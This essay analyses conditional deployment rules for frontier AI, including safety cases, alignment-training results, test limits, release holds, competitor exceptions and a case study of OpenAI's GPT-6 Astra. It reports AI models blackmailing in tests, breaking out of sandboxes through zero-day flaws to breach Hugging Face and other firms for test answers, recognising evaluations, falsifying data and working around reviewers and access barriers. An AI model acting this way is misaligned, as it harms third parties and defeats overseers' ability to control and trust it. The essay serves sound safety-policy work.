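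The obvious method was to train on dilemmas like those in the tests, using examples in which the AI behaves well. About 10,000 such examples reduced the rate of misbehaviour on three tests from 22 to 15 percent. When the AI also explained its ethical reasoning in the examples, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and a larger set of these examples reduced it to about 1 percent. But training on dilemmas like those in the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without making it much less common.

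Training that looked nothing like the tests was more successful. In one dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI only gives advice. Training on it did as well on the tests as training on the larger set of dilemmas, with about a twenty-eighth of the data, and the resulting model also did better in an audit. In another experiment, training on stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent.

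Requiring developers to teach principles may not be enough, because the result depended heavily on how the researchers prepared the data. When they left out the final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, misbehaviour rose from about 1 percent to 19 percent. Training with or without that step would satisfy a rule that required "training on ethical advice".

Earlier stages of training also matter. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) showed that two models given identical alignment fine-tuning can end up with different values, depending on which documents about their intended behaviour they were trained on beforehand. A rule that specified only the fine-tuning method would treat those two models as equally safe.

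Kutasov and colleagues showed that some training methods carry over better than others, but they did not show that any method carries over everywhere. Mythos 5, which is newer than the models in their experiments, still went beyond the exercise in AISI's tests. A standard can sensibly require developers to disclose their training methods, but it should not accept any method as proof of alignment.

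### What a clean test result can prove

Behavioural tests at least measure the result, and the nine bad runs in 43 show that they can find serious problems. A rule should treat such a failure as strong evidence of misalignment. It is harder to know what to conclude when a model passes.

If a model completes 1,000 simulated tasks without misbehaving, testers can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate on tasks like those is below about 0.3 percent. A model that performs 100,000 tasks a day could still fail up to 300 times. Most of those failures might be trivial, but a single serious one could do great damage if the model has access to important systems.

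Even that bound assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use, which it may not if it recognises the tests. If it recognises nine out of ten tests and always behaves well in those, a failure rate of 0.1 percent in tests would correspond to 1 percent in real use. This problem arose in the investigations of Mythos 5. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and AISI agreed that it was the most aggressive model tested, but disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised that they were being evaluated. A rule based only on the newer models' scores would not distinguish between these explanations.

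Developers can also train for the test, deliberately or not. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, had a blackmail rate near zero after training on artificial dilemmas similar to the test. In situations unlike those in its training, it still misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. A standard with a fixed, published test would encourage every developer to make the same mistake of training for the test.

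Lynch, Hughes and colleagues built new simulations and found frontier models covertly changing code, helping users commit fraud, mislabelling transcripts to influence later results and coaching whistleblowers. A developer that had tested only for blackmail would have missed all of these. The rule should therefore require audits whose scenarios stay hidden from the staff who train the model, and require testers to replace the scenarios regularly.

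Records of real work are also useful evidence, because they show how a model behaves when it is not being tested. But searching records is difficult. Anthropic first looked through about 141,000 transcripts of hacking evaluations for signs that Claude had reached the internet. It found three of the four break-ins, but the search had missed a group of transcripts that contained the fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts of tests, training and other activity, and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. It found no further incidents of similar or greater severity. This result is reassuring, but it depends heavily on Claude's ability to recognise its own misbehaviour.

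### Who judges the safety case

A safety case can combine all this evidence, including the training methods, hidden audits and real transcripts, with reasons to believe each piece. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the staff member responsible for the policy then decide whether the argument is strong enough.

Companies can struggle to interpret their own models' failures impartially. According to the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, whose criticisms appear in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic told Congress that the break-ins were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later backed away from that statement, and its chief executive, Amodei, accepted that the company could have handled the matter better.

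METR provided an outside review of the August safety case. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from the models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and gave less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training.

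They were much more critical of the argument itself, which they called "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring, one of the main safeguards in the case, was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

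A conclusion that risk is low will not last long if it depends on the model's limited capabilities. If the next model is much better at covert action, the developer loses its strongest reason for calling the risk low and has to rely on the safeguards and alignment evidence that METR found less convincing. A conditional deployment rule instead needs evidence that gets stronger as the model becomes more capable.

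Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight and worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. METR had extensive non-public data for its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again agreed that the risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

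Some critics doubt that METR can do this job. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR's staff have social ties with employees of AI companies, which METR discloses, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The October review shows that METR is willing to criticise Anthropic in public, but it does not answer the objection about authority, because nothing in Anthropic's policy required the company to withhold a model if METR found the argument inadequate.

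### Is an imperfect requirement worth having?

Every form of the requirement has serious faults, but delaying a model to satisfy one can still be worthwhile because looking for evidence tends to uncover problems that the developer can then fix. Claude 4 was the first model family that Anthropic assessed for alignment during training, and the assessment found several problems, including blackmail. Those findings prompted the research by Kutasov and colleagues, and Anthropic used the methods they describe to improve its later models.

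Having to write a case for publication also brings out facts that outsiders would otherwise not learn, including ones that do not reassure them. *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz's commentary on the August document, lists several such disclosures. Anthropic had often let grading during training put pressure on the models' written reasoning, which can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good and so make that reasoning less useful as evidence. It had also trained directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and had once given unmonitored, unrestricted agents access to sensitive resources. Another commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

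Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has worked on METR's investigations, thinks the emphasis on judging safety cases is premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that companies' safety claims are still too imprecise to verify or disprove, and that it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught models to game alignment benchmarks. She would rather companies and outside investigators publish much more of the underlying evidence, in enough detail for other scientists to reach their own conclusions and for competing companies to try the same methods.

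A rule can require that evidence now, even though the science is unsettled. But Anthropic made its disclosures under a policy that did not automatically hold back a model because of them. Once an admission can delay a release, staff have a reason to describe a problem more favourably, or not to look for it. The rule therefore has to specify some of the evidence a developer must provide, so that the developer cannot pass by investigating less.

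### A clause for a standard

A standard could adopt the following clause today:

> If a developer cannot rule out that a model could carry out a severe cyberattack or act of sabotage without human direction, it shall not deploy the model, inside or outside the company, until it has published a safety case. Isolated testing may continue. The case shall state each claim it relies on, the evidence for that claim, and what finding would refute it. The evidence shall include audits whose scenarios the training staff have not seen, how often monitors detect an agent that testers have built to be hostile, and all known incidents of serious misbehaviour. An outside reviewer shall have access to the unredacted case, the training records and a sample of transcripts that the reviewer chooses, and shall publish a judgement on whether the evidence supports the case. If it does not, the developer shall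 not deploy the model. A case that relies on the model's limited capabilities shall not cover a more capable model.

Most of this has a precedent. Anthropic already publishes safety cases, Kutasov and colleagues used separate audits to find the limits of their training, and OpenAI suggests testing monitors against a hostile agent. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of misalignment risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so outside review can cover several companies.

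The weakest point in the clause is the word "supports", because there is no agreed standard for how much evidence is enough. In METR's October review, the reviewers thought that the risk was low but that the report was far from adequate for ruling out misalignment. One reader of the clause could decide that the models' limited capabilities supported the case and let Anthropic deploy them, while another could decide that the argument had failed and hold back models that the reviewers considered low-risk.

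## Writing the clause that withholds release, and its exceptions

The drafter has to decide what the rule stops when a safety case fails or a filter is not ready. Of the twelve company frameworks METR compared in December 2025, nine contained conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. Most of these conditions are only a sentence or two long, which leaves companies a lot of freedom to decide what counts as deployment and when they can resume it.

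### What the hold withholds

G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, wrote one of the clearest versions of this clause. G42 has four levels of protection against misuse and four of security against theft. If the company cannot achieve the level of misuse protection a model needs, the model's deployment "must be restricted". If it cannot achieve the level of security the model needs, further development of the model's capabilities "must be paused".

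These two holds make sense because the missing safeguards expose the model to different people. When a filter is missing, the danger comes from users, so withholding release removes most of it while engineers finish the filter. A thief, however, can steal the weights before release, and each further round of training makes them more valuable. Pausing training stops that increase but doesn't protect the weights that already exist. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic therefore suggested moving them to an isolated network, and promised to delete them if no temporary measure was good enough.

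G42's clause does not cover a model that is secure and well filtered but misaligned. Such a model could do harm inside the company without triggering either hold. The clause also does not define "restricted", which could mean anything from a total ban to release only to a short list of approved customers.

A drafter can avoid both problems by listing each kind of access and the safeguards it depends on:

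| Activity | Who can reach the model | Safeguards whose absence should stop it |
|---|---|---|
| **Further training** | Research staff, and anyone who breaks in | Security for the weights, and containment if the model can act during training |
| **Internal deployment** | Staff, and AI agents working for them | Evidence of alignment, monitoring, and limits on what the model can access |
| **Vetted access** | Selected customers | Identity checks and account monitoring |
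| **Public release** | Anyone with an account | Filters that resist jailbreaks, and quick repairs |
| **Weight release** | Anyone, permanently | None would survive the release, so the model itself must test below the threshold |

Vetted access is the easiest of these exceptions to extend too far. OpenAI accepts it as a safeguard if the company can show that the people given access will not use the model to cause severe harm. This is useful when defenders need a model that would be dangerous in general use, but the risk grows with the number of applicants. If one applicant in 10,000 were malicious and vetting caught 90 percent of them, a programme with 1,000 applicants would have about a 1 percent chance of admitting a malicious user, while one with 100,000 would admit one on average. A clause that allows vetted access should therefore limit the number of users.

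The hold also has to cover changes to a model already in use. Otherwise, a developer could get a limited version approved and add the dangerous parts later. Under OpenAI's framework, letting customers fine-tune a model, publishing its weights or adding a significant feature counts as a new deployment if the earlier safety reports no longer reasonably apply. The framework also covers AI agents used only inside the company if they substantially advance what such systems can do.

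### Is public release the right gate?

Public release is a convenient point for the main check because outsiders can see when it happens and the company can keep studying the model until then. It also suits the threat of novices making weapons, since few of a company's own staff are likely to want to make them. But in the summer of 2026, several companies' models did harm during testing, without anyone releasing them for that purpose.

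On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken out of an internal hacking test and entered Hugging Face's production systems. The test environment had no direct internet access, and the models could install software packages only through an internal server. They found a zero-day vulnerability in that server's software and escaped through it, then moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test and broke in to get them. One of their methods combined stolen credentials with more zero-day vulnerabilities. OpenAI's security team noticed the unusual activity, and Hugging Face's team separately detected and stopped it on their own systems.

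One of the models was a research prototype that OpenAI had never intended to release, so a rule that applied only at public release would not have covered it. The other, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already publicly available, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing* (2026). But testers were running it with fewer refusals and without the classifiers that block dangerous requests from customers. Approval should therefore cover a model together with its safeguards, and turning those safeguards off should require a new decision.

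OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the internet connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the security firm that helped run the tests. One of the three models was an internal research model that Anthropic did not intend for general release.

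The UK AI Security Institute reported its own incident with Mythos 5 on 4 August, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Later that month, Meta revealed that one of its models had hacked another organisation during testing. It was the third time in recent weeks that an AI model had improperly accessed another company, according to CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*.

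These incidents are strong evidence that a check at public release comes too late for models that can hack. But moving the check to internal deployment would not have prevented them, because they all happened during tests of dangerous capabilities, which a conditional deployment rule requires. If the hold also stopped those tests, the developer could not find out whether the model was dangerous.

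Testing during a hold therefore needs its own conditions. The draft clause on alignment lets "isolated testing" continue, but environments described as isolated may not be. OpenAI described its environment as highly isolated, and Anthropic's models were told they had no internet access when they did. A better clause would require that no single compromised program can open a path to the internet. OpenAI began working to this standard after the breach, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The clause should also require someone to check from inside the environment, before each test, that the internet connection is closed.

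A check at internal deployment is still necessary for other reasons. A developer that cannot release a model could use it to build the next one, and might be further ahead of its competitors when the hold ends. Anthropic's policy requires it to publish a risk analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models it has already analysed. This gives outsiders information they would not otherwise get, but the company can use the model before publishing anything.

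OpenAI has shown that a hold on internal use is possible. Immediately after the breach, it stopped running frontier models that could execute code or use internet-connected tools in its research clusters. Staff then decided which kinds of work could safely resume, and moved safety and alignment work to the more secure systems first. OpenAI reported that the hold came at great cost and caused long delays. A company under less public pressure might not have accepted these, which is a reason to write the internal hold into the rule beforehand.

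### Who decides, and what ends the hold

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews the evidence and can recommend release, ask for more tests or find the safeguards inadequate. But the chief executive, or someone they choose, makes the final decision and may accept any residual risk, so in practice one person can end the hold. At Anthropic, the chief executive shares the decision with the officer responsible for the policy.

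Any executive who decides whether to hold a release will know how much each week of delay costs. A rule can partly offset that pressure by making a hold easier to start than to end. For example, any one of three named officers could start a hold, but all three would have to agree to lift it. OpenAI already uses a similar default for security alerts. When its monitoring system raises a highest-priority alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

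The standard for lifting the hold matters just as much. Microsoft promises to pause until "mitigation practices evolve to meet the risk", but does not say how anyone would know that they had. OpenAI must halt development at its Critical level until it has "specified" adequate safeguards. Read literally, this would allow work to resume once staff had written the specification, although the framework elsewhere requires the safeguards themselves during development. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" without a stated level of assurance.

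xAI uses numbers instead. To deploy a model, it requires the model to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. Anyone with the questions could check these results, but both standards are weak. If each attempt had an independent 5 percent chance of getting an answer, someone who tried 20 times would succeed at least once about 64 percent of the time. A clear standard still has to be demanding enough to prevent the harm.

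Google DeepMind's 2025 framework allowed the company to treat its security as adequate if it matched that of other models with similar capabilities. This is reasonable when the other models are well protected, but if they are all easy to steal, every company can cite the others and none has to improve its security.

A company can also end a hold by changing the rule. If a Meta model seems to make a catastrophic attack possible, Meta pauses development and investigates whether other barriers would still prevent the catastrophe. If it finds some, it updates its framework with the new scenarios and assesses the model again. Investigating further is sensible, because the original threat model may have been wrong. But by then the company has a finished or nearly finished model that it wants to keep developing. An outside reviewer should have to agree to any rule change that would end an existing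 hold.

### Models that are already released

Sometimes a developer discovers a dangerous capability, or a serious flaw in a safeguard, after people have started using the model. A rule that applies only to new releases would leave that model online.

In this case, Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed the company to first use temporary measures that gave the same assurance as the missing safeguards, such as blocking some answers or sending questions on a dangerous subject to a less capable model. If those measures were inadequate, the company would replace the model with one below the threshold until the full safeguards were ready.

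This sequence avoids cutting off every customer because of a problem in one subject, but it needs deadlines, or the temporary measures could become permanent. Developers also need to prepare for withdrawal, since a customer may have built the model into a product that will not work properly with an older one. They should tell customers in advance that the model could be withdrawn, and keep a replacement available.

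Deleting the weights is more drastic and would also destroy evidence about what went wrong. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted its prototype and barred its researchers from using it. This is a better first response if the encryption keys are secure, because investigators can still study the model. None of these measures works once the weights have been published.

A clause covering all of this might read:

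> If a required safeguard is missing or has failed, the developer shall stop every use of the model that depends on it. Without adequate protection against misuse, the developer shall not offer public access, but may give access to no more than 500 named, vetted users. Without adequate security, it shall stop further training and move the weights to isolated storage. Without adequate evidence of alignment, it shall stop all internal use except contained testing. Any of three named officers may start a hold. All three must agree to lift it, and an outside reviewer must confirm that the safeguard has passed a test chosen before the hold began. If the model is already public, the developer shall block the dangerous uses within 24 hours, and shall withdraw the model if it has not restored the safeguard within 14 days.

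The numbers are only illustrative. The 14 days, for instance, should depend on how quickly someone could cause harm with the model.

### Exceptions for competitors

A developer that obeys this clause may lose customers to one that doesn't. If the competitor's model is just as dangerous, withholding release may also do little to protect the public. Many drafters have therefore added an exception.

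In his 2024 paper on if-then commitments, Karnofsky suggested an "escape clause" under which a developer could stop following its commitments if a competitor that did not follow them was close to building more capable models. METR had proposed a similar exception in 2023, but it would have required a developer using it to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. This disclosure would make the exception embarrassing to use and warn the government that voluntary rules were failing.

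According to GovAI, Anthropic's first policy had a much narrower exception that applied only in an extreme emergency, for example if a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The wider exception, in a footnote to the second version from 2024, allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then also have to make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate.

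OpenAI added its own exception in 2025. It can adjust the safeguards it requires if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. It must publicly acknowledge the change, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) summarises the exception as "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported that the provision drew criticism.

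The condition about staying more protective prevents OpenAI from falling below the worst developer, but on its own, it would let OpenAI fall almost that far. If the other company's safeguards stopped 50 percent of determined attackers and OpenAI's stopped 95 percent, OpenAI could weaken its safeguards until they stopped only 51 percent and still be more protective. The condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, but whether it does depends on how OpenAI measures the increase in risk.

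There is a good argument for some exception. If anyone can already download a model that gives the same help with weapons, withholding a second model denies people its benefits without making an attack much harder. In that case, the second model's marginal risk, the risk it adds to what other models already pose, is small.

### How five small risks become a large one

The difficulty with marginal risk is that every developer can make the same argument. Suppose that five developers would each refuse to release a model if it alone created more than a 1 percent chance of catastrophe per year. Each considers an increase of 0.3 percentage points small enough to accept because of competition. All five then release models with weakened safeguards, and each model adds an independent 0.3 percent chance. The chance that at least one of them leads to a catastrophe is:

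1 − (1 − 0.003)^5 ≈ 0.0149, or about 1.5 percent

The total is well above the 1 percent that any of them would have accepted from a single model. By the time the fifth developer decides, the other four have already raised the risk to about 1.2 percent, so the fifth can correctly say that the risk will be above 1 percent whatever it does.

The problem gets worse if the models are substitutes for one another. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 1.5 percent if at least one poorly protected model is available, and zero if none is, because attackers need only one. With five such models on the market, removing any one leaves the risk at 1.5 percent, so every developer can show that its own marginal risk is zero. Yet the developers could eliminate the whole risk by acting together.

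A rule can expose this by making each developer calculate what would happen if everyone with a comparable model used the same exception. In the first case, the developer multiplies 0.3 by five, gets roughly 1.5 percent and has to refuse. In the second, it compares 1.5 percent with zero and also has to refuse. An exception could include this requirement:

> A developer may weaken a safeguard because of a competitor only if the same tests show that the competitor's model has the same dangerous capability and is available without that safeguard. The developer shall estimate the total risk if every developer of a comparable model did the same, and shall publish the estimate. The change lapses after 90 days unless the board renews it.

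Real estimates would be far less certain than these figures, and a developer could choose estimates that suit it. The calculation would also be too strict if a competitor had already published its weights, because cooperation could no longer bring the risk back to zero. In that case, the developer should compare the risk with the lowest level still achievable.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

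In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its promise to pause with a policy that depends much more openly on what competitors do. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry. For example, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its existing safeguards against known biological and chemical weapons whatever its competitors do.

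It will delay development or deployment because of competitors in only two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automated research:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
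- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for safety, Anthropic will delay as needed until its own safeguards are at least as good.

Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it is better than its own and Anthropic could adopt it at similar cost. It would not necessarily delay a model until it had done so.

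Neither commitment to delay covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, when the temptation to weaken safeguards would probably be greatest. The second commitment could also fail to apply if a competitor were merely secretive, because Anthropic might not get the evidence it needs. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack enough information to tell whether a commitment applies, and says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances.

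The new policy addresses part of the problem in the five-developer example. When Anthropic thinks its models pose significant risks, it must acknowledge this even if they add little to the risk from other developers. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of Anthropic's directors, must approve the risk report. Publishing the total risk does not reduce it, but it prevents the company from calling the danger small because its own contribution is small.

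Anthropic's main argument is that one company cannot control the total risk. If it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on leading models. Anthropic also says its models had come close to some thresholds without clearly crossing them, so it could not make a convincing public case that the danger had arrived. Finally, it says governments had become more interested in competitiveness and economic growth than in AI safety.

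Critics accused Anthropic of breaking a promise. It had called the old policy "a public commitment" not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Some critics recalled employees telling them that the policy tied Anthropic to the mast, like Odysseus, who had himself tied up so he could not steer towards the Sirens. Others said people had made career decisions because of it. They argued that if the promise had always depended on competitors, Anthropic should have made that clear, and that a promise is not a commitment if the company can rewrite it whenever it becomes inconvenient.

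Karnofsky replied that he had never seen a voluntary pause as a core goal of these policies. He had expected them to push companies into building safeguards and to give regulators something to copy. He thought such a new kind of policy was bound to change fundamentally, but he wished the original had not given such a strong impression of unilateral commitments. He expects that, in the current political climate, a company pausing alone would look alarmist and help its competitors recruit staff and raise money.

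GovAI's researchers were concerned at first but became more positive after studying the policy. They noted that the old exception had made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle, and they had already doubted that the company would pause. The new policy also left Anthropic's existing safeguards in place. Even so, they thought the change made Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking a promise to pause would have attracted far more public scrutiny than publishing a report in which the company admits a high risk and justifies going ahead.

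The critics are right that a footnote doesn't excuse the impression Anthropic gave, particularly if its own staff repeated it. Anthropic may still be right that an unconditional promise was unwise. The prediction that companies will not pause alone looks weaker since August, when OpenAI paused some training for a few weeks over Astra, but a company can survive that much more easily than a pause that might last for years. Whichever kind of promise a company makes, it should print any exception next to the commitment and state who can change either.

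### Pausing together

Developers could agree to pause together so that competitors don't continue while one of them waits. Under such an agreement, a developer whose model crossed a threshold without adequate safeguards would notify the others. All of them would then stop work on comparable models until someone showed that the safeguards worked. A hold would put each company at less of a disadvantage because its competitors would be waiting too, and the fifth developer in the example could no longer argue that the other four had already released their models.

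The agreement would need a way to check that nobody was secretly continuing. Training runs are hard to see from outside, and a company that cheated for three months could gain a large lead. The agreement would also have to include every developer who could build a comparable model. Karnofsky believes some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a competitor's pause as an opportunity. If he is right, an agreement among only the most cautious companies could only change who is in the lead.

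Antitrust law is another obstacle. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially suspicious of agreements to limit output. The European Union has a similar prohibition. An agreement to delay new models limits what customers can buy, even if the companies have good reasons for the delay.

A safety motive might not be a sufficient defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The US Supreme Court rejected the argument because it amounted to claiming that competition itself was unreasonable. AI companies could try to distinguish their case by limiting the pause to models that had failed a specific safety test, but a court might not agree.

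Companies can reduce the legal risk if each publishes its own conditional rule and decides alone whether to apply it. Anthropic's commitments about competitors take this form, since they describe how Anthropic will respond to what others do and don't require anyone else's agreement. Companies can also share information about dangerous capabilities and safeguards while keeping prices and release dates to themselves. But a company that takes these steps still has no assurance that its competitors will stop when it does.

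For more certainty, companies could ask the US Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. The letter would not prevent private lawsuits. Congress could also pass an exemption for safety pauses, but established companies could use a supposed safety problem to delay a newcomer's cheaper or better model. The exemption should therefore cover only short pauses that an outside body has approved on the basis of a published test result.

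### Holding everyone to the same rule

A law that imposed the same hold on every developer would remove the need for a private agreement. A regulator could also consider the total risk, which no single company has much reason to do. In the five-developer example, the regulator might require safeguards that cut each model's contribution to 0.2 percentage points, which would keep the total just under 1 percent. Nobody can measure such small risks accurately, so the regulator would have to write capability thresholds and safeguard tests like those a company uses. If a sixth developer appeared, the regulator would have to tighten them.

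National laws leave out foreign developers. Anthropic suggests that countries harmonise their requirements, including their standards of evidence, so that companies do not gain by moving to the most lenient country. Until they do, a strict country would face the same problem as a company that pauses alone, although a country with a large market can require foreign companies to meet its rules before selling there.

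Karnofsky has found that regulators are much more willing to require what companies already do than to impose something new. That is a good reason for companies to adopt safeguards they can afford, but it also means that if companies stop voluntarily withholding release, regulators may be less likely to require it. GovAI's researchers thought Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation if it considers the problem too large for one company.

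Some existing rules come closer to a mandatory hold than the argument over Anthropic's policy might suggest. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to continue developing, selling or using a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable. This commitment covers internal use as well as release. But METR's excerpts from the code show that each company defines its own levels of risk. Five companies could therefore all follow the code and still create a total risk that none would have accepted from a single model.

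## The rule applied: OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, August and September 2026

GPT-6 Astra is the first model that OpenAI has placed at the Critical level of its framework, for its hacking ability. On 7 August 2026 the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra had crossed the threshold, and it released the model to the public 27 days later. It explained its decisions at several points, so outsiders can compare most of them with the rule.

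### From first doubts to release

OpenAI reached its first conclusion on the night of 6 August, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, better protected the model's weights, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and testing. A White House official confirmed that OpenAI had voluntarily told the government that it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

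OpenAI also paused some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks. In September, it wrote that it had done this after the Hugging Face breach to secure its training systems and expand its monitoring. But in August it had told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the breach, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), which described the pause as the company's first over safety. OpenAI gave no exact dates for the pause in these announcements, so it is hard to tell how much of it was due to the framework. If the breach was the main cause, the pause is weak evidence about whether a rule can stop a company when nothing has gone publicly wrong.

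On 18 August, OpenAI reported that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Smaller runs continued so that staff could check the safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. Many other jobs involving Astra also remained paused until staff could move them to more secure systems.

On 28 August, once its new safety and security requirements were in place, OpenAI restarted the large run, which was for future versions of Astra. It continued to hold back some smaller experiments. It formally designated Astra as Critical on 1 September and released the model on 3 September. Most customers got a version with restricted hacking abilities. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work. Defenders were to get wider access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

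### How OpenAI decided that Astra was Critical

ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. Astra scored 100 percent, even at the lowest reasoning effort tested. This was its most striking score but also the least informative, because the model starts with a description of each flaw and its fix, while OpenAI's threshold mainly concerns flaws that nobody has found yet.

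Some of the answers may also have been in Astra's training data. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and safeguards, describes a task in which Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was supposed to use, then recalled a different published flaw and succeeded with that.

To reduce this contamination, OpenAI built a new set from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra took control of the target far more often than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, while writing much less text. It also found and used two zero-day vulnerabilities that were not part of the test. Results on the new set are better evidence of skill than results on the old one, although the tasks still start from known flaws.

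The expert-led work came closest to the threshold. OpenAI gave Astra a goal, the source code of a widely used browser, standard research tools and up to 64 helper agents. Experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but could not suggest ideas or steer the research. After 29 hours Astra had broken out of the browser's protections, but the experts found that the test copy lacked some of the defences in the public version. OpenAI asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, and Astra did so in another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra started from an ordinary user's account on a well-protected operating system and gained full control within 12 hours. OpenAI reported the flaws to the software's maintainers and did not name the products.

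OpenAI's threshold refers to "many" systems, and it isn't clear that two are enough. In tests of real software and hardware by the security firm Irregular, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for Sol, and found zero-day vulnerabilities in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, which is some evidence that it fell short of the threshold.

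A company could have cited Irregular's results to justify rating Astra only High. OpenAI was probably right to make the more cautious choice, because an attacker could do severe harm without breaking into every hardened system, and tests like these show only the least that a model can do. Another internal test gave more concrete evidence of the danger during development. OpenAI built 22 challenges around software similar to what it uses itself, including some that helps contain its models. Astra solved 10 of them and Sol solved one.

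OpenAI also had to assess Astra in its other two tracked areas, and treated the model as High for biological and chemical weapons and below High for automated AI research. One of the biology tests shows how refusals can hide a capability. Astra correctly answered 63 percent of 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, compared with 80 percent for the experts. But it had refused many of them, and when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90 percent. That method overstates what the model knows, which is the safer error when deciding whether the model needs safeguards.

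### The safeguards and their results

OpenAI had to protect against people misusing Astra and against Astra doing harm without being asked. The table compares Astra with Sol on tests of both risks. The research group Apollo Research ran the last test, and the other results are OpenAI's own.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused jailbreak requests for help with hacking | 59% | 91.5% |
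| Tried to attack off-limits systems during very hard hacking tasks | 56% | 0% |
| Tried to get around an automated reviewer that had blocked an action | 5% | 0% |
| Worked around a warning or access barrier in an office task | 64% | 19% |
| Serious misalignment flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |
| Falsified data in a simulated research task | 36 of 100 runs | 17 of 10,000 runs |

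The jailbreak figures measure only the model's own refusals, without the classifiers that screen conversations in the released product. Astra still complied with 8.5 percent of the requests. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 20 would succeed at least once about 83 percent of the time. The comparison with Sol may also favor Astra because, according to the system card, OpenAI's fixed jailbreak tests use prompts designed to defeat earlier models. However, half of the prompts came from an attacking program that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training.

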